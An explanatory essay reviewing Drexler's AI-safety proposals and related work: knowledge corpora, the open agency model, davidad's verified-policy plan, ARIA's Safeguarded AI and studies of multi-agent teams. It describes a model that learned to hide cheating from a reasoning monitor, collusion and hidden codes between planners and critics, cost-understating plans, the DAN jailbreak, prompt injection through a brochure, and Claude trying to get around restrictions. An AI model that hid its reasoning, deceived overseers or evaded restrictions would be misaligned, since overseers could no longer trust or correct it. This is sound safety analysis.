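Developers found another way to share knowledge among services. They train one foundation model on broad data, then adapt it to each job with a little further training. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post, points out that training every service from scratch might make sense when training takes little compute, as it mostly did in 2018, but not when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At that scale, training a hundred services separately would take 10²⁷ operations. If adapting a foundation model took 10²²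 operations per service, training the model once and adapting it a hundred times would take 10²⁵ + 10²⁴, or about a ninetieth as many.

A QNR corpus would therefore have to offer something that a foundation model's weights do not. The strongest advantages Drexler suggests are that a corpus could identify its sources, be updated with little compute, and allow models to be smaller. But a corpus used alongside a foundation model does less to keep services narrow than he hoped in 2019, because the model using it is already general.

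Whatever makes services more competitive could also make agents more capable. The possible applications listed in Drexler's 2021 prospectus include agents that can reason in an informed way about actions, consequences and human preferences. The reviewer warned that QNRs, if built, would probably speed up learning in agents. In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler concedes that better knowledge can accelerate war and job losses as well as medicine. He would still bet on better outcomes, because broad knowledge also helps people foresee the consequences of their actions and find agreements that benefit everyone.

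The reviewer later returned to the 2022 post and judged that QNRs might modestly speed up AI capabilities and do somewhat more to make alignment easier. Nobody has measured either effect, so this is a guess. The balance also depends on who owns the corpus. The reviewer thought the most obvious outcome was that Google would use the approach for things like placing advertisements, and that a few competitors would copy it within months.

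### Changing meanings and missing graphs

One commenter noticed that neither the 2022 post nor the prospectus mentions drift. Words change their meanings as knowledge grows, and neural representations also drift, even in mice. If a new encoder only rotates its embeddings, a single transformation can convert all the old ones, but a change of concept is harder to handle. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excludes Pluto. A 1990 entry giving the number of planets as nine was correct when written, and its source has not changed, but it is wrong under the new definition. The corpus would have to record which sense each entry uses and work out which other entries the change affects. Links to dated sources would help establish the sense but do little to identify the affected entries.

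Another reader could not see how a system would turn a Wikipedia article into a graph automatically. The reviewer replied that one text might have several graphs for different purposes. Developers might train one graph to answer questions about what an author believes. Another might estimate the reliability of each claim in a book from the reputations of the works it cites. A system would then have to translate these graphs into a common format. After reading more, the reader understood part of the idea but still could not define its core.

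### What developers built

Most developers who give a language model an external store fill it with text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. It then finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of a question and adds them to the model's input. The embeddings are used only for search, and people can read the text and trace it to its source. Drexler considers this useful but crude. The model has to work out what a passage means every time it is retrieved, often without its context. A passage that begins "It failed at 180 degrees" might be retrieved without the sentence that names the part.

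Other systems add a graph. In 2024 Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft described GraphRAG, which uses a language model to extract people, places and other items from documents, link them, sort them into groups and summarise each group. They tested it with broad questions about a collection of podcast transcripts. Another language model rated its answers more comprehensive than those of ordinary retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons. These ratings measured coverage, so they show little about whether the answers were true. The graph is structured like a QNR, but its labels and descriptions are in words, so a person can check them.

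Meta's Large Concept Model, also from 2024, instead represents each sentence as a single vector, called an embedding. It predicts the embedding of the next sentence, which a decoder turns into text. On a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 23.5 for summarizing English news, compared with 20.7 for a Llama model of similar size. The embeddings are not tied to any one language, as Drexler wanted, but the model does not keep a store of what it has processed.

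| System | Lasting store | Explicit graph | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Yes | No | Text |
| GraphRAG | Yes | Yes | Text |
| Large Concept Model | No | No | Sentence embeddings |
| QNR corpus (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Embeddings |

In March 2025, Drexler introduced the large knowledge model, his own successor to the QNR corpus. It would store bundles of embeddings that a language model can take in directly. *LLMs and Beyond* describes a vector database that would find bundles by their meaning and a graph database that would track named things and how they are related. Each bundle could point to its sources and to other bundles. The design is still a proposal, but it is more definite than the 2021 one because both kinds of database are mature technologies.

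The successor is also more careful about truth. A large knowledge model could describe what people claim to know, along with their evidence and disagreements, without judging who is right. Drexler compares the detailed science of measuring the Earth's shape with the much thinner support for a flat Earth, and concludes that "impartial representation bends toward truth". This is plausible where one side has made most of the measurements, but less so where people have written a large literature supporting a false belief. A system would then have to judge the quality of the evidence as well as record it.

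### Reasoning that people can read

Drexler's preference for vectors conflicts with a safety method that became important after his Oxford work. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of misconduct. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two automatic monitors on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. In one test, the monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while the one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

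Written reasoning gives developers evidence of what a model computes, though not a full record, and they would lose much of that evidence if models reasoned in vectors. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes urged developers to consider this potential loss when choosing new designs.

Reasoning in vectors has advantages. In late 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model, GPT-2, to feed a vector from its last layer back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. On logic puzzles that required searching through many connections, this raised accuracy from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97%, and the model generated far fewer tokens. A vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a word usually commits the model to one. But on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 42.9% with written reasoning to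 34.1%.

Models can also exchange vectors. In 2023 Chau Pham and colleagues had language models debate by sending weighted averages of word embeddings. A model that gave "worn" a 60% probability and "cracked" 40% could send a point between the two. This addresses a problem close to Drexler's original complaint about choosing words. Accuracy rose modestly, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, compared with debates in words.

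The more a machine language can express that English cannot, the more an English translation leaves out. Omitting the exact colour of a scorched seal matters little for safety. But a translation could also omit a message from an AI that proposes designs to the AI meant to criticise them, and Drexler's defence against collusion depends on limiting such messages.

Developers could measure the problem by translating vectors into text, encoding the text again and giving services only the new vectors. If the services' success rate falls from 90% to 89%, the translation has kept nearly everything they need, but a fall to 60% means they were relying on something that overseers could not read. Drexler's idea of a fixed list of embeddings might also help, because auditors could test the meaning of each one in advance, though a system could still hide a code in how it combined them.

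Drexler expects a large knowledge model to make reasoning easier to examine, because each conclusion would link to the entries behind it. An overseer could use these links to check whether the evidence supports a conclusion, but not to learn what a system intended to do with that conclusion. The conflict is therefore smaller for facts than for plans. For example, a service could consult vectors that describe the damage to a seal and still have to write its repair plan in English for someone to approve.

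## The open agency model: separate roles for planning, criticism and action

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) proposes organising large projects around a written plan that people have to approve. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and other AI systems carry it out in small steps while monitors watch the results.

The proposal starts from the fact that a language model can produce many different outputs from one prompt, and that its users discard most of them. Drexler thought planning was a natural task for such a model. It can plan without having a stake in whether anyone adopts its plan, because people decide that and other systems carry out the plan.

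### From a goal to a factory

Building a factory is one of Drexler's examples. The project might go as follows, with invented figures throughout:

1. People set a goal as a prompt. A company asks for a factory that can make 50,000 heat pumps a year, cost at most £80 million and open within three years. It attaches a sketch of the site and the designs of two earlier factories.
2. Generative models propose plans. Four different models write 50 plans each. Simple software rejects 140 that exceed the budget or leave a step unexplained, so 60 remain.
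3. Critics compare the plans. Separate AI models look at cost, ground conditions, safety and the effect on neighbours. They recommend five plans and list their doubts about each.
4. People choose. The company's board picks one of the five and asks for changes to its delivery yard.
5. Agents carry out small steps. One arranges a ground survey, with a limit of £60,000 and six weeks. It has no authority to buy land or sign a building contract.
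6. Monitors check the results. The survey finds soft clay, and a monitor that played no part in the planning estimates that the foundations will cost an extra £4 million.
7. The planning models propose revisions, and the board decides whether to change the foundations, move the building or give up.

The board releases money only at review points, and keeps £5 million in reserve:

| Work before the review | Money released | Total spent by the review |
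|---|---|---|
| Ground survey, talks with neighbours | £0.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Detailed design and permits | £3.5 million | £4 million |
| Foundations and building | £26 million | £30 million |
| Machinery and trial production | £45 million | £75 million |

The company loses £0.5 million if the survey shows that the site is hopeless, but it will have spent £75 million if a flaw appears only when the machines start. The reviews therefore protect the company well against mistakes that show up early, but much less against a plan that goes well until the last stage, as a competently deceptive plan presumably would.

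Drexler accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for tasks that one person with quick reactions can do, such as driving a car or playing a board game. Building a factory takes many skills and several years, and organisations already divide the planning, decisions, work and auditing among different people. He argues that merging all of this into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and that any gain in simplicity would be an illusion. He also points out that people already divide roles this way when they use AI for small tasks. For example, a travel assistant suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and software makes the bookings. The engineering-design service he described in 2019 worked similarly, but the open agency model pays more attention to what happens after someone approves the design.

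### Agents and agencies compared

Drexler compares the two approaches on four standard problems of AI safety:

| Problem | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | The agent may defend its goals against change | Planning models take each new goal as a prompt |
| Interpretability | Plans may be internal and opaque | Planners write their plans out for others to use |
| Power seeking | Open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power | Each task has a limited time and budget |
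| Alignment | People may get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals | People go on developing and directing many systems |

A commenter on Drexler's post objected that the middle column describes a badly designed agent. Developers can give a single agent a deadline and a budget, and can require it to write down its plans. The right-hand column assumes an agency that works as intended, but corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many members with separate roles and can be very hard to turn from their goals.

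A corrigible planner does not make the whole project corrigible. In the factory example, a planning model would accept a new goal immediately, but by the third review the company has spent £30 million and signed contracts with suppliers, and dozens of agents have tasks that assume the project will continue.

The comparison is fairer if the single agent and the open agency get the same safeguards, but then the difference between them shrinks. A single agent that submits its plans to a board, works within a budget and has an outside monitor is already a simple open agency. Drexler's case is strongest for the outside monitor, because a system that plans the work, does it and reports on it may hold the only records that would reveal a false report.

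### One model in every role

Unlike the AI services of 2019, an open agency does not depend on specialised systems. Drexler warns that the open agency model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill the roles, and writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Separate copies of one large model, whatever its ability, could write the factory plans, criticise them and carry them out, each with its own prompt.

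The open agency model deals with Ngo's argument that a general system would outperform a collection of specialists, because one general system can fill every role in the model. It also gives up a protection that Drexler valued in 2015, when he wanted AI components to lack the facts they would need to cause trouble.

Safety then rests on the arrangement around the model:

- Each copy receives only the information and permissions that its role requires.
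- Critics do not share the planners' blind spots or aims.
- People can tell a good plan from a bad one.
- No single step can do more damage than people are prepared to accept.

The first condition is much more reliable if software enforces it. The cost critic could ignore a prompt telling it not to contact suppliers, but it can't contact them without a network connection. Claude has tried to get around restrictions during ordinary work, which is a good reason not to rely on prompts.

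One model can fill all the roles, but the arrangement is safer if at least the critics are a different model. The second condition calls for this because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Role architectures

Drexler developed this part of the idea in *Role Architectures*, a companion post of 30 March 2023. The post considers why work should be divided into roles if one intelligent model can do everything. Drexler replies that if the same model can help design the roles and then fill them, there is no reason to give up the transparency and control they provide.

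Drexler expects extra roles to cost very little. Two similar roles may differ only in their prompts. If a role needs further training, the developer pays for it once and can use the result in many copies, whereas a company has to train every new employee. Repeating a task or cross-checking an answer takes computing time rather than paid staff time.

One argument against such structure comes from the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, that simple methods with plenty of data and computing tend to beat complicated ones. Shah had made a similar point about the 2019 report. Drexler answers that the lesson is about how developers build and train models, and has little bearing on how people should use them: "A universal model would not imply a universal prompt." This is a good answer about design, but whether a model with one prompt will finish the job more cheaply still has to be measured.

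The post assumes that developers will not align language models well. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently misbehaved under the persona Sydney, and users had found a prompt called DAN that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. Drexler attributes these failures largely to companies letting the public ask the models about anything. A model in a role gets particular inputs and can take only certain actions. Making a cost critic behave well while it reads plans and price lists is easier than making a chatbot behave well with everyone. The advantage shrinks when the model has to read material from outsiders, since a supplier's brochure could contain instructions meant for the critic.

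Drexler also wants tasks to be episodic. Each task starts with the same fixed model and no memory of earlier tasks, and the copy of the model doing the task stops when it has finished. He notes that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model can spend ten minutes on a plan for the next thirty years, and only the people and systems that take up the plan then have to pursue a goal for that long. This answers worries about long projects better than his 2019 position did, when he counted a two-year research project as a bounded task.

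A three-year building project still needs some memory, at least a record of what the board decided and why. Drexler accepts lasting stores of information for focused purposes, such as the design library in his earlier proposals. He wants the entries to be readable, so that auditors can trace where information came from and how systems used it. In a sarcastic footnote, he describes how AI systems could gain a shared memory that nobody designed. Companies let the systems read the internet and give the systems' outputs to people, who may post them where the same systems can read them.

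In *Role Architectures*, Drexler considers language models a best case because they offer great ability without goals of their own, and a worst case because stories about AI taking over the world make it easy to get them to play a character with that goal. His claim about goals applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and he allows that reinforcement learning from human feedback could create strong preferences. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily, so a company filling these roles today would start with a less neutral model than he had in mind.

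### Davidad's version

Before Drexler's post appeared, David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, had used the term "open agency" for a plan of his own in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published on 20 December 2022. His forum profile lists FHI among his former affiliations, so the term may have been in use there, but neither he nor Drexler explains in these posts who coined it.

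Both men separate planning from action. In Drexler's scheme, critics and people read a plan before anyone acts on it. Davidad wanted a computer to prove that the plan satisfies written safety conditions. In outline:

1. AI systems help people build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which people understand as well as they understand existing science.
2. Other AI systems help people express their wishes and fears in the language of the model.
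3. A planning system searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does well by those wishes.
4. A checking program tries to prove that the policy meets the safety conditions.
5. A bargaining procedure picks a policy that no other policy could improve on for one group without making another worse off.
6. Representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy the policy, which then hands short tasks to narrower systems.

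The model of the world has to represent ignorance, so Davidad uses infra-Bayesianism, which works with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose experts disagree about whether the chance of a flood at the factory is 1% or 3% a year, and the wall around the chemical store fails in 5% of floods. An ordinary calculation might average the two estimates to 2%, which gives a yearly risk of 0.10%, so the plan would pass if the risk had to be below 0.12%. Davidad's checker would have to use the worst figure, 3%, which gives 0.15%, so the plan would fail.

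AI doesn't have to be trustworthy to speed up the checker. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 89 × 97 with one multiplication, whoever suggested it. Similarly, AI systems can search for a proof and a simple program can check each step. A hostile system could waste the checker's time but could not get a false proof accepted, whereas a hostile critic in Drexler's scheme can approve a bad plan.

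The drawback is that a proof is useful only if the model and the conditions are right. If the model leaves out the lorries that queue across the factory's fire exit, a valid proof that everyone can get out in four minutes is worthless. Davidad thinks people can review formal descriptions on the necessary scale, and cites Google's code, in which at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. He also hopes that a fairly short list of conditions would rule out the worst catastrophes, so nobody would need to formalise human values in full.

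Davidad's aims were far more ambitious than Drexler's factory. His plan was meant to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity, and he suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades. Drexler's agencies move in small steps, with plans open to revision, while davidad would deploy one very capable policy after proving a great deal about it. He argued that if any of his technical assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is reasonable if the failure is that nobody finds a proof, but less convincing if the model omits something important, because the proof would still pass the checker.

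Nobody seems to have published even a small working example. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains the scheme, later expressed regret that after two years there was still no demonstration in a simple setting such as the video game Super Mario.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

Davidad took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, where he became director of the Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and began in mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

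The programme has since dropped much of that. In a November 2025 interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad described how it had dropped an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought models would soon have many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money. He already expected to reject all the applicants when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection.

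ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for uses such as energy networks. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director and davidad became technical adviser. Ammann adds in a new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

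The programme now builds open-source tools that let many AI agents write software and control systems, along with machine-checked proofs that the results behave correctly. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Davidad's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. In early December 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals from "blue teams", which will build such software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. Each team's award is £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

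One part of the open agency idea has held up well. AI systems that nobody has to trust propose code and proofs, and a small program that people do trust accepts or rejects them. A proof checker is an excellent critic here because it doesn't share the AI systems' blind spots and can't collude with them. But the method needs properties that people can state exactly, which a firewall has and a factory plan mostly lacks. ARIA's change of course is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. The technical work continues, but the hope that the world would agree to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers lasted less than three years.

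### Budgets, misleading plans and speed

Commenters on Drexler's post also raised problems that would arise even if every component behaved fairly well. One pointed to the competition for money. Suppose one model plans a factory that will cost £78 million and reports that figure, while another plans one that will cost £90 million but reports £72 million. If the critics spot the understatement 40% of the time, the costlier plan wins the other 60%. If the company keeps the planning models that win most often, or trains new ones on winning plans, it will gradually select for models that understate costs, even if no model intends this.

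Another commenter replied that there is also strong pressure the other way, because every plan stays in the records and people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. This should work for costs, which auditors can compare with the original estimate, if the company builds enough factories for them to notice a pattern. It works less well for harm that falls on other people or appears years later. Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote to *Role Architectures*, where he compares AI systems to domesticated species. People spread the species that appeal to them, including harmful ones like tobacco as well as food crops like corn.

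Reviewers may also approve a plan without understanding what it will do. Drexler argues that a plan has to be readable because other components must act on it, and that people can reject any plan with a poor explanation. This ensures that a contractor can follow the instructions, but a reader may still not foresee the result. "Install the supplier's remote maintenance software" is a clear and accurate instruction that may also let an outsider shut down the factory. One commenter concluded that, to check for deception in any design, developers would have to examine a network's internal activity while it was planning. Drexler's model allows this, but its interpretability would then no longer come only from the separation of roles.

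Another commenter doubted that generating many plans and choosing one is worth much. Choosing one of 200 plans conveys fewer than eight bits (log₂ 200) of information about what the board wants. Even choosing one of four billion would convey only 32 bits, and a plan for an advanced task contains thousands. The commenter suggested replacing selection with repeated feedback. The calculation is right, but the board also writes the prompt, and a fifty-word note about the delivery yard can carry hundreds of bits. The open agency model's value therefore lies more in criticism and revision than in the number of plans.

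People are the slowest part of the model. One commenter doubted that an open agency could react fast enough to defeat a hostile AI system. Another then suggested that an AI model could judge whether each plan meets human preferences, so that the whole process would run at machine speed. The first commenter accepted this as the intended meaning. But letting an AI model judge the plans would remove the board from the fourth step, and *Role Architectures* states that choice is a human function. Both readers were sympathetic to the model, yet within a few messages they had given up human choice to make the system faster. Competing companies will have stronger reasons to do the same, given the demand for agents that finish whole jobs.

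Under Drexler's earlier distinction between tactical and strategic decisions, a unitary agent can run the fire alarm while the board chooses the factory. The difficult cases fall between the two, such as defending the factory's computers during an hour-long attack. The board could approve responses in advance, but attackers would look for situations those responses do not cover.

### Teams of models against single agents

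By 2026 many developers were combining language models into teams with separate roles. They usually do this to improve results rather than safety, and most experiments leave out the step where a human chooses. The experiments can still show the drawbacks of separating the roles and how well AI systems check one another.

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks. With one older model missing from two of the sets, this made 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning rounds. The closest arrangement to Drexler's has a coordinator that divides the work and checks the results:

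| Tasks | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulations, another can read a company's filings, a third can study its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Minecraft planning, by contrast, consists of short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. When a team did the same task, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the supplies unnecessarily, and only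 the third did any of the essential work. Building a factory involves both kinds of work, so a sensible agency would divide the surveys among agents and assign each sequence of dependent steps to a single agent.

Working in a team barely changed performance on average (−0.3% across all tasks and kinds of team). Extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, they will pass that level on more tasks, so the gain from separate roles should keep shrinking on any given task. The threshold is rough, since the researchers' formula explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks each, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

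The results are awkward for Drexler's claim that merging the roles would have serious disadvantages, because on these tasks merging them did no harm on average. But his claim was about projects that take three years and put £75 million at risk, and none of these tasks does either. Separate roles are also affordable where mistakes are expensive. Kim and colleagues found that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. If a single agent can plan the factory for £1,000 of computing, even the least efficient team would cost £6,200, which hardly matters in a budget of £80 million. For a company that handles millions of small requests, the same ratio could make separate roles too expensive.

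A team can owe its success to extra computing instead of its structure. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens, using three families of models. The questions required several linked steps, and the single agents did as well as the teams or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If a planner reads the evidence X and passes on a message M, and a critic forms its answer Y from the message alone, then

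I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A critic who sees only a summary of the ground survey cannot recover what the summary left out. Teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when they can spend more computing.

This exposes a conflict within Drexler's proposals. To prevent collusion, he wanted few channels between components and little shared knowledge, but a team loses the most information under those conditions. A designer could let critics read the original evidence but not the planner's messages, which would keep them informed without letting the planner influence them.

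Debate between models has also done worse than its early supporters hoped. *PACE* (2026) reviews several comparisons that gave each method the same budget. In one, Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models about 5,500 times and found that debate often did no better than asking for several independent answers and taking the most common one. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling from one model matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. These results support the part of Drexler's model in which many proposals compete and most are discarded, more than they support letting the proposers discuss their plans with one another.

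*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that even capable models performed worse in pairs than alone. The experiments used tasks that either model could have solved by itself, so any shortfall came from coordination and not from lack of ability. The size of the loss varied with the task and the pair.

### How teams of models fail

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a coordinator that checked the work seemed to limit errors. From the records of each run, they estimated that mistakes multiplied wasted work by 17.2 in teams whose members never exchanged information, but by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and teams that never exchanged information failed on 63%, a ratio of about 1.2. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, how much errors multiplied had no significant effect on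 success.

Critics can also do damage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives case studies from forecasting. In one, models criticised one another's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a minority that was right. In another, models worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A few cases can't show how common these failures are, but the first suggests an easy precaution: each critic of a factory plan should record its verdict before seeing anyone else's, and the board should see the dissent as well as the majority view.

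The best-known classification of such failures comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied more than 200 records of teams at work, from seven different software frameworks, and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. Human annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The failures fell into three groups:

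- About 42% came from the design of the system, including the instructions that developers gave.
- About 37% came from misunderstandings and poor cooperation between agents.
- About 21% came from missing or inadequate checks on the result.

These are shares of the failures, so they do not measure how often a team fails. Some failures in the first group could also happen to a single agent with bad instructions. Those in the second group result directly from dividing the work. The third group is the most worrying for Drexler's model, which relies on critics and monitors to catch what the other roles get wrong. Cemri and colleagues found that better design could help, but concluded that many failures need more complex solutions.

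Later work has focused on communication. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a classification that could help monitors notice trouble early. It draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same warning signs appear in discussions that reach the right one. A monitor that stopped the factory project at every such sign might interrupt a lot of good work.

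Most of these studies score the final answer, but a safe agency also has to stop harmful steps that don't affect the answer. Planted flaws could test both this ability and the independence of critics. Researchers could hide dangerous instructions, such as the one about remote maintenance software, in otherwise good plans. They could run the test first with one model in every role, then with different models as critics, and finally with people making the choice, to measure how much each separation helps.
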